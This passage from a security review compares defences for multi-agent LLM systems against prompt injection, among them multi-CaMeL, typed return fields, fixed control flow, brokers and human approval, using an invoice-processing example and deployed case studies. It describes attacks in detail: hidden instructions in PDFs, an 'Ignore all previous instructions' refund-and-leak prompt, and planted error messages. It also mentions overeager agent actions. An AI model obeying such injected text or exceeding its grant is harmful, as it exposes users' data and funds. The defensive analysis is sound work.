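Protecting each agent with CaMeL didn't stop an orchestrator from pasting untrusted text into its instructions to another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevented this with an extension called multi-CaMeL. Each request between agents contains a message, which the receiving agent's planner reads, and a set of variables, which the planner can use by name but can't see. The interpreter refuses any request whose message depends on a tool's output. It also keeps the tags attached to the variables, so a policy can still apply after several handovers.

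Even if a summary of job applicants contains a hidden instruction, the notification agent's planner now receives only an order to send the supplied content to the supplied recipient, so nothing in its input prompts it to add a second email.

None of the 949 attacks succeeded with any of the five models. Few had succeeded even when each agent was protected separately, so the benchmark could show little improvement. The better reason to use multi-CaMeL is that its design closes the remaining path. On AssetOpsBench, it lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point with the two strongest models.

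The guarantee still depends on the interpreter, which inherits a flaw from CaMeL. A variable can keep its trusted tag even when untrusted data determined whether the program changed it. Multi-CaMeL also covers only hierarchies in which each agent has a single caller, and the tests ran without data policies. Untrusted data can still affect which of the steps allowed by a program are run.

### Typed return channels

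A looser design lets the orchestrator read a sub-agent's answer, but only in a form too narrow to hold an instruction. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) bars free text and allows only four types of value: whole numbers, decimals, yes or no, and a choice from a list the developer has vetted.

In one case study by Jacob and colleagues, an online shopping agent has to consider customer reviews, which anyone can write. A quarantined agent reads each review and returns two whole numbers, one for how strongly it supports the product, from 0 to 10, and one for its relevance. In another, an agent that fixes software receives a bug's file name, line number and type instead of the original report. The standard Dual LLM pattern can't handle either task because the privileged agent would receive no information about the reviews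 or the bug. Jacob and colleagues report that injections no longer succeeded in any of their three case studies.

The choice left to an attacker can be counted in bits. If an attacker controls a field with *k* possible values, and the orchestrator reads it *n* times, the attacker has at most

n × log₂ k

bits of influence. For the company's invoices, the fields might be:

| Field | Possible values | Bits per invoice |
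|---|---|---|
| Is this an invoice? | 2 | 1 |
| Which approved supplier sent it? | 20 | 4.3 |
| Order number, up to five digits | 100,000 | 16.6 |
| Amount below €10,000, to the cent | 1,000,000 | 19.9 |

Together they give an attacker about 42 bits, roughly enough to encode nine letters. If a single orchestrator reads the fields of 60 hostile invoices, the attacker can encode about 530 letters. A model is unlikely to read amounts of money as a coded message, but Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists to rule this out. Their four types still allow a whole number with no upper limit, which can encode text of any length, so each number needs a range. Starting a new orchestrator for each invoice stops the bits from adding up across invoices.

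An attacker may also gain influence through signals outside the answer, such as a call's timing or failure. *L3M* (2026) describes a reader that can return one of three words. This limits each call to about 1.6 bits, but only if those other signals reveal nothing more. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for agents' memory, hides failures by giving the planner the same kind of reply whether a search found nothing, the reader failed or the requested item doesn't exist.

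Bits measure how many outcomes an attacker can choose between, not how bad those outcomes are. If a yes from the mail reader is enough to release a payment, one bit can cost the company €9,999.

A valid field can also hold the wrong answer. The hijacked mail reader might name a supplier who sent nothing, or report €9,400 for a bill of €940, and both answers would pass a format check. Jacob and colleagues exclude such misleading inputs from the threats they address. *CAGE* (2026) makes the related point that a record can pass validation and still be the wrong one.

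The remedy is to compare the answer with a source the attacker can't change. Checking the order database would show that the €9,400 is false, and the supplier's file can provide the bank account. This doesn't help if the attacker knows a real order number and its amount.

Typed fields can't handle tasks that depend on explanations, tone or unexpected details, such as answering a customer's question or following a repair manual. They also fail when the developer hasn't foreseen a category. An invoice in a foreign currency may need a field that doesn't exist, so the form should have an "other" option that sends the document to a person.

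### Fixed control flow

Control flow is the choice and order of an agent's actions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, collect six designs that protect it. Their shared principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Two of the six are the Dual LLM pattern and the kind of program CaMeL writes. The other four are simpler:

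| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still influence | Tasks it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | A model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results | Anything not on the list, and any follow-up |
| Plan-then-execute | An agent commits to its tool calls before reading any data | The contents of those calls | Tasks in which a result determines the next tool |
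| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which a second step combines | The answer for the attacker's own document | Tasks that need the documents' full text together |
| Context-minimisation | Software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Whatever the model derived from the prompt first | Replies that depend on details in the deleted prompt |

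For example, a user might ask an agent to send the day's schedule to a manager. The agent commits to reading the calendar and emailing that manager. A malicious calendar entry can change what the email contains, but it can't add another tool call or change the recipient.

The protection depends on how narrow the permitted calls are. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that commits to using only the commands for finding and moving files. An injected instruction could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive.

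The paper also describes an assistant that searches a user's files for invoices. In the map-reduce version, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it contains an invoice. Malicious instructions in a file can make the model count it as an invoice, but an attacker could get the same result by writing a convincing fake invoice.

The ten case studies that accompany the patterns are worked designs without measurements. For an assistant that handles email and calendars, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider it very unlikely that untrusted data should determine which actions the assistant takes, so they expect to lose little by fixing the plan in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that committing to a plan early caused most of their failures. Both may be right about their own examples, since confirming an invoice involves fewer surprises than diagnosing a machine.

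ControlValve, which Jha and colleagues proposed in October 2025, applies fixed control flow to a multi-agent system. It determines in advance which sequences of agents a task may use, adds rules for each transition, and blocks calls that break them. For the invoice task, it might allow a path from the mail reader to the records agent and then to the notification agent, with a rule that the last step may only confirm a matched order.

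Such rules are an alternative to alignment checks, in which a model judges whether each step serves the user's goal. Triedman and colleagues planted false error messages calling for a step that looked like a sensible way to do what the user asked, which shows why this judgement is unreliable. A fixed sequence with no code-running agent would block that step however sensible it looked.

The sequence has to be right, though, and a model may write it. Xu and colleagues measured this problem on single agents. IPIGuard has the agent's model draw up a graph of tool calls before it reads any results, DRIFT has it write an expected sequence and a checklist of arguments, and Progent has it write a permissions policy. Ordinary code then enforces whatever the model has written.

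| Defence | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Harmless tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 40.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 214 | 35.7% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

A model's mistakes let attacks through when it writes rules about what is allowed, as in Progent, but mostly just stop the task when it writes the program itself, as in CaMeL. Larger models didn't write safer rules. Within the Qwen3 family, attacks on Progent succeeded 3.0% of the time with the smallest model and 14.2% with the largest. These figures may not carry over to frontier models, because even the largest models in the study are small by current standards. Another reason for caution is that the researchers ran all these defences as competitors to their own system.

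In their own system, CapLite, software, not the model, derives the rules from the tools' descriptions. Before it reads any data, the model lists every action that would change something, and nothing can add to that list later. The software then allows an action only if the user's request states the recipient, the amount and any other value that determines whom or what the action affects. Otherwise CapLite asks the user. CapLite doesn't restrict the text of a message, so an injection can still put false statements in an email to the right person.

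CapLite can't repeat a step for each record it finds or choose an action based on a result. Maria's request to process the new invoices contains no addresses or order numbers, so the system would have to ask her about every confirmation.

Rules also can't settle every decision in advance. *CAGE* includes a proof that if an action is safe after one tool result and unsafe after another, a rule that ignores the result must be wrong in one of the two cases. For example, a system that must pay for goods only after delivery has to check the delivery record. A fixed plan can include that check only if someone thought of it beforehand.

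### Replacing the orchestrator with code

If a company handles every invoice the same way, it doesn't need a model to coordinate the work. A developer can write a short program that does the following for each attachment:

1. It has the mail reader return the supplier, the order number and the amount, and rejects any value outside the agreed range.
2. It asks the broker whether the order and the amount match.
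3. If they do, it sends the fixed confirmation to the supplier's address on file. If they don't, it puts the invoice in a queue for Maria.

The records agent and the notification agent are now unnecessary, because a database lookup and a form letter don't require a language model. The mail reader's reach also shrinks:

reach(mail reader) = own(mail reader) ∪ {confirm a matching invoice, queue an invoice}

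A fixed order of agents would not achieve this by itself, as the attacks on AutoGen's Round-Robin mode showed. The program has to control what each agent receives as well as when it runs.

The main drawback is that a developer has to write and maintain every workflow. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly note that a file assistant with hard-coded commands is secure but loses most of the benefit of a language model. A company can recover some of that benefit with an action-selector. Maria types a request in her own words, and a model chooses one of the existing programs without seeing any mail or results. She is still limited to tasks that someone has written a program for.

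### A separate orchestrator for each task

For work that varies too much for a script, the company can start a new orchestrator for each task and give it only that task's grants:

| Task | What the orchestrator may do | Reads outside mail |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices | Match orders and send fixed confirmations | Yes |
| Audit | Export the customer list to the auditor's address on file | No |
| Customer questions | Look up one customer and draft a reply for an employee to send | Yes |

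Together, these orchestrators can do nearly everything the original one could, but an attacker who hijacks the invoice orchestrator can't export the customer list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend such application-specific agents because they doubt that general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model can offer reliable guarantees.

The separation fails if one orchestrator acts on notes or folders shared by another. It can also fail if the orchestrators are launched by a model that reads the results of one task before choosing the next. An attacker's text in those results can then reach the launcher, which can start any task in the table. The launcher should therefore be ordinary software, or a model that sees only what employees type.

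This approach rules out tasks that need several sets of permissions at once. Suppose Maria wants the assistant to read the complaints in the company's mail, find the affected customers and write to each of them about their problem. That task needs access to outside mail, customer records and outgoing email. The company can split it so that the first orchestrator returns a list of order numbers and the second uses them to send a letter Maria has written. But every customer then has to get the same letter, because the second orchestrator can't read the complaints.

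### Human approval

When a system can't safely make a decision by itself, the usual fallback is to ask a person. In 2023, Willison predicted that users would learn to click "OK" on these requests as fast as possible.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. This is consistent with that prediction but doesn't prove it, because most of the requests were probably harmless and approving a harmless request is correct. Measuring carelessness would require knowing how many harmful requests users approved. Anthropic also reports that users paid less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grew, and that experienced users let the agent proceed automatically about twice as often as new ones.

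If Maria had to review 60 confirmation requests a day, she would see about 1,260 in a month of 21 working days, and an attack might succeed if she wrongly approved just one.

Careful people can miss an attack too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an email can carry stolen data in invisible characters, and that a spoken interface makes review harder. They also warn against exempting actions that seem safe, such as messages to colleagues, from review. A hijacked assistant could write to a colleague in the user's name and ask them to approve something dangerous.

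Anthropic's auto mode reduces the number of approval prompts by having software approve the safer actions. It catches about 83% of what Anthropic calls overeager behaviours, in which an agent does more than the user wanted, before they take effect. That figure may not apply to an agent under an attacker's control.

McKerchar would reserve human approval for actions that are hard to undo and for changes to an agent's own tools, credentials or network rules. These changes matter because one bad approval can affect everything the agent does afterwards. McKerchar also wants each approval tied cryptographically to a single request, for example with a passkey, so that an agent can't forge or reuse it.

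A cryptographic signature doesn't help if the person misunderstands the request. The broker should therefore write the approval screen itself, with the action, the destination and the number of records. Maria then reads that the request is to send 20,000 customer records to an address the company has never used, whereas a compromised agent might have told her that the supplier needs "a routine verification".

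Requiring human approval rules out work that has to run overnight or respond within seconds, and it takes up time the assistant was supposed to save. When a task's next step depends on a stranger's message, the safest option is for Maria to read the message and type a new request in her own words. This gives the orchestrator a trusted instruction but doesn't save Maria the work of reading the message.

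## The controls combined in reference designs and deployed systems

No single control protects the office assistant, so suppose the company has all of them in place when the attacker's PDF arrives. Each agent runs in its own virtual machine, and a broker holds every credential. Maria's request to process the invoices starts a new orchestrator with a narrow grant. The mail reader can return only a few typed fields, and labels stay attached to everything the agents read or save.

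### The invoice attack with every control in place

Each row of this table assumes that the attacker has got past the controls in the rows above it.

| Attacker's step | Control | Assumption it rests on | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text takes over the mail reader | The model's training, which only makes this rarer | The attacker hasn't found a wording that works | Control of everything the mail reader returns |
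| The mail reader's code looks for other files or contacts the attacker | Sandbox and egress proxy | Neither has a flaw the attacker can exploit | The report to the orchestrator |
| The code searches for passwords | Secret broker | No approved service repeats a password in its reply | Any request the broker's rules allow |
| The report demands the customer list | Typed fields | Software checks every field against a fixed range | A false summary, with the wrong supplier or amount |
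| The orchestrator requests the list | The task's grant, then the integrity label | Someone wrote the grant correctly before any agent read the mail | Yes or no answers about guessed orders |
| The notification agent emails the attacker | Fixed message, sent only to the supplier's address on file | The address on file is right | A wrong but permitted choice, such as confirming a false invoice that matches a real order |
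| The orchestrator saves a malicious note for later | A label stored with the note | Every place where agents can write keeps labels | A stalled task, because an agent that reads the note loses permissions it needs |

No control reliably stops the first step, so the design must assume it succeeds. If the other assumptions hold, the attacker never gets the customer list. A dishonest supplier could already cause most of the remaining harm with a convincing false invoice.

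An attacker can also stall tasks on purpose. Maria's grant allows 60 order checks before noon, so 60 malicious PDFs could use them up and leave genuine invoices waiting. Raising the limit would give the attacker more guesses at order numbers.

### A healthcare company's nine agents

Neither of the two built systems described here has all of these controls. *Caging the Agents* covers nine agents in production at a healthcare technology company, where a leak of patient records could trigger a legal duty to notify the people affected. Saikat Maiti, who wrote the paper, is vice president of trust at Commure. His design has four layers:

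- gVisor isolates each agent's container.
- A second container beside each agent holds its keys and makes authenticated requests for it.
- Each type of agent has its own list of permitted network destinations.
- The prompt identifies the sender of each message, marks untrusted content and gives the model five rules, such as not to treat quoted text as commands.

The first three layers work whatever the model does. Maiti calls the fourth the most brittle, because the model has to cooperate.

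The abstract describes the architecture as deployed, but a later section calls the four-layer version the "current migration target". The results come from an older fleet of ordinary virtual machines. The latest version of that fleet had a firewall, connection logs and DNS filtering, but it still kept keys in files and had neither gVisor nor a separate allowlist for each agent. Maiti does report giving all nine agents the five rules, which come from the layer he trusts least.

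On 11 March 2026, an auditing agent named Tony checked the fleet and found four high-severity problems on three machines, including 12 keys in one agent's start-up file. It fixed them the same day. Four medium-severity problems, all involving secrets in workspace files, remained open. The other six machines had nothing above low severity. The paper describes a 90-day deployment, but its dated events, from the first machine image to the audit, span just over five weeks.

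Maiti also claims that the design directly mitigates nine of eleven cases from an earlier red-team study of similar agents, but nobody ran the attacks against the design. His table supports only eight, because one case was helpful cooperation that needed no defence. For two of those eight, the only defence is the prompt layer.

A company has little reason to invent faults in its own system, so its report is good evidence of the ones it admits to. This report shows that a production fleet handling sensitive work had keys in readable files, and that the worst cases took a day to fix. It can't show how many attacks the new design would stop, because the person who designed the controls also assessed them and no outside team attacked the fleet before and after the changes.

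Tony creates a further risk because it can log in to all nine machines and reads files that other agents can write. A hijacked agent could leave instructions in those files and, if Tony followed them, reach the whole fleet. Maiti acknowledges that Tony is the most valuable target and keeps a log of its actions that Tony can't alter. He suggests that future designs use ordinary scanning software or separate the scanning from the repairs. Ordinary software seems the better choice, since finding exposed keys and wrong file permissions hardly requires a language model.

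### Google's refund agent

*Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that Google published as open-source code. The agent reads a customer's request, writes a short Python script to calculate the refund and records the result in a database. In the example attack, a customer with a $149 order tells the agent to ignore its instructions, refund $10,000, approve the transaction and print the host computer's environment variables, which may contain keys.

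| Control | Does it stop the $10,000 refund? | Does it stop the theft of keys? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed database writes | No | No |
| gVisor sandbox without network access | No | Yes, if the sandbox contains no keys |
| Rule-based gateway | Yes, if its rule on amounts is right | Only for keys in formats it recognises |

The agent signs every change it makes, and the database verifies the signature before saving the change. In the recommended set-up, the signing key never leaves secure hardware, but a hijacked agent can still use that hardware to put a valid signature on a $10,000 refund. Signatures do stop an attacker who alters a $149 refund directly in the database, and they show which agent made each change. The demonstration uses a shared secret in place of the hardware key, so any program that can check a signature there can also forge one.

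The sandbox limits a script to 64 MB of memory, a tenth of a processor and five seconds. A script that prints its environment variables gets the container's, not the host's. The script has no network connection, so it can't send them to an attacker directly, but its output goes back to the agent, which could include it in a reply.

Only the gateway is left to stop the payment. It applies fixed rules to prompts, replies and database queries. One rule matches phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", but as printed it misses the attack in the post, which begins "Ignore all previous instructions". The accompanying test uses different wording, which the rule does catch.

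The rule on amounts blocks the $10,000 refund in the example, but it only checks whether a query that updates the orders table contains the text "149.00". A query that set the refund to 10000.00 for every order with a total of 149.00 would pass. A production gateway would have to read the refund as a number and compare it with the order's total in the database.

This is demonstration code, which Saboo and Dong don't present as a finished product. Still, it shows that moving a decision outside the model doesn't make the decision correct. They recommend testing the rules automatically after every change, which would catch many mistakes but miss any that nobody thought to test for.

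### Anthropic's tiers and their critics

Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) introduces a guide that sorts controls into three tiers and sets out an eight-phase workflow for putting them in place. The workflow covers identity, access, sandboxing, inputs and outputs, and memory. The announcement, dated 27 May, calls the tiers Foundation, Advanced and Optimized. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), by a company that sells access-control software, calls them Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced, and summarises them like this:

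| Area | Foundation | Enterprise | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Cryptographic identities and short-lived tokens | Certificates, with both sides proving who they are | Keys in hardware and proof of which software is running |
| Access | Fixed roles that deny by default | Rules that consider context, and temporary extra rights | A new decision for each action, and rights that expire with the task |
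| Isolation | Services accept only named callers | A sandbox for each agent | Hardware that protects data while programs use it |
| Inputs and outputs | Format and pattern checks | Filters for known attacks and suspicious meaning | Classifiers and human approval |

Fixed API keys don't qualify even for the lowest tier. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Enforcing Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework* goes further, arguing that agents should be given no credentials at all, an approach that a secret broker makes possible.

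The tiers depend partly on an organisation's size and maturity, which are a poor guide to the controls the office assistant needs. A small company might choose the Foundation tier, which doesn't require separate sandboxes for its agents, but the attacker's PDF is just as dangerous to a small company as to a large one. It makes more sense to choose controls according to what the agents can reach. Pomerium's summary also lists no control that keeps untrusted text from influencing an orchestrator's decisions. Its top tier relies on human approval and on classifiers, many of which failed against the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues.

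The harshest review, *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, calls the security content competent but objects that the guide names no authors and cites no sources. According to the review, the guide traces zero trust to a 1994 doctoral thesis and then skips to NIST's 2020 publication, leaving out the Jericho Forum and Kindervag. It also merges separate civilian and military requirements into a single 2027 deadline for all US federal agencies. These errors don't weaken the controls, but without sources a reader can't check why a control belongs in a particular tier. For someone building a system, the more important complaint is that the guide lists Claude Code features without explaining how to use them.

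The same review praises the guide's test of whether a control makes an attack impossible or merely tedious. In the invoice example, limiting the records agent to 60 lookups a day makes copying the customer list tedious, while having the agent return only yes or no makes it impossible to copy names and addresses that way. The reviewer doubts that tedious controls are worthless, since attackers also have to pay for the models they use.

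Resilient Cyber, a more favourable review, points out that most organisations haven't finished applying zero trust to people and ordinary software. It places most of them in the lowest two of the four stages in a US government maturity model. A company at those stages may have no reliable identity service for its agents. OpenAI's paper for companies deploying agents also starts from identity management and zero trust.

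### Government guidance

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, released joint guidance on 1 May 2026 with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK (CISA, 2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this advice rules out the office assistant as the company first built it, because the records agent could read customers' payment histories.

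One of the guidance's scenarios resembles the invoice attack. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses, and can change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

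Several of the recommendations match controls that have held up well in other work:

- A central decision point should check identity and permission for each request.
- Separate agents should read, coordinate and act, with delegations that expire.
- Agents should not be able to write to logs or change their own privileges.
- The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

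The agencies also suggest that several agents jointly approve moderate-risk actions. This is weaker protection, because one malicious document can mislead every agent that reads it, and consulting more agents helped little in the tests by Mao and colleagues. The guidance includes no test results for any of its recommendations.

NIST's work is at an earlier stage. In February, it published a draft concept paper for a possible project, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST (2026) invited comments until 2 April on how to identify agents, authorise and audit their actions, and limit prompt injection. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for super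 intelligence, in place of "AI". NIST has released a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub, but is still asking whether a practical demonstration would be the best next step.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post based partly on those comments, identifies five bad habits: sharing people's credentials with agents, using long-lived keys, granting broad access, running agents under a user's own account and relying too much on human approval. It also warns that a hijacked agent could ask the user for a password through the Model Context Protocol, which lets agents request more information during a task. Approval screens don't address this risk. To narrow authority as it passes along a chain of agents, the post points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development. The frameworks that Dantuluri and Sundi examined don't narrow authority this way by default.

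### What the company still has to trust

All these designs move trust from the agents to ordinary software and the people who configure it. An error in an agent can cost the company whatever that agent's permissions allow. An error in one of these components can affect every agent at once:

| Trusted component | What an error there can do |
|---|---|
| Broker | Expose every credential it holds, or let one agent use another's |
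| Egress proxy | Let data leave every sandbox that depends on it |
| Policy | Permit the same harmful action for every agent it covers |
| Identity service | Let one program pose as another, so that it can use the other's tokens |

An error in a trusted component can also defeat several controls at once. In the invoice table, the broker protects passwords, checks the grant and restricts email. If these three controls were independent and each failed against one attack in a hundred, all three would fail together against one in a million. If a single bug in the broker defeats all three, they could fail together against as many as one in a hundred.

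The custom proxy that let files leave Cowork was one of these trusted components. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* describes a gateway that can carry all traffic between agents, and between agents and their tools, on Google Cloud. A company can then enforce its rules in one place, but a wrong rule there can affect every connection.

Concentrating trust this way is still a sensible tradeoff. A broker doesn't interpret the text in a PDF as instructions, and it applies its rules the same way every time, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly than a language model. They can also keep it small, as Dantuluri and Sundi did. The company could run separate brokers for email and customer records, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the other's credentials. According to Pomerium, Anthropic's guide calls for companies to review, version and sign agent configurations as carefully as program code,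 and the broker's rules deserve the same care.

A broker should refuse requests when it can't reach a decision. The company then has to accept that a broken broker stops every agent that depends on it.

### Latency, policy writing and lost visibility

Infrastructure controls appear to add little delay. *Caging the Agents* estimates that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, compared with 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for a model's response. File reads take 20–40% longer, which matters little for agents that spend most of their time waiting for a model. Maiti doesn't explain how he measured these figures, but the delay Jin and colleagues recorded for their broker was also small, at fractions of a millisecond.

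Controls that use another model or a person take longer. Anthropic inspects tool results before they enter Claude's context and accepts the delay, without saying how long it is. It notes that a small, fast model can do the inspection. CaMeL's extra tokens and failed tasks are a much bigger drawback than this delay, and an action that needs Maria's approval may wait for hours.

None of these designs comes with an estimate of how many hours the policies take to write and maintain. Maiti notes that network allowlists need regular updates as services change their addresses, and that developers need temporary exceptions. For the office assistant, someone has to define the fields and their ranges, keep the supplier file correct, write a grant for each kind of task and decide which data stores are trusted. That work is about the same whether the company processes 60 invoices a day or 6,000, so it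 is the greatest burden for small companies.

Isolation also hides activity from the company's monitoring software, as it did in Cowork's virtual machine. The Australian Cyber Security Centre adds that agents can start sub-agents or extend delegation chains without operators seeing, and that tools may act outside the monitored area. Logging everything only partly solves this, because the logs become long and repetitive. A broker's log is more manageable because it records only the requests that need permission, but it shows what an agent did and not what led the agent to do it. If the attacker's invoice matched a real order, the log would show a routine check and confirmation.
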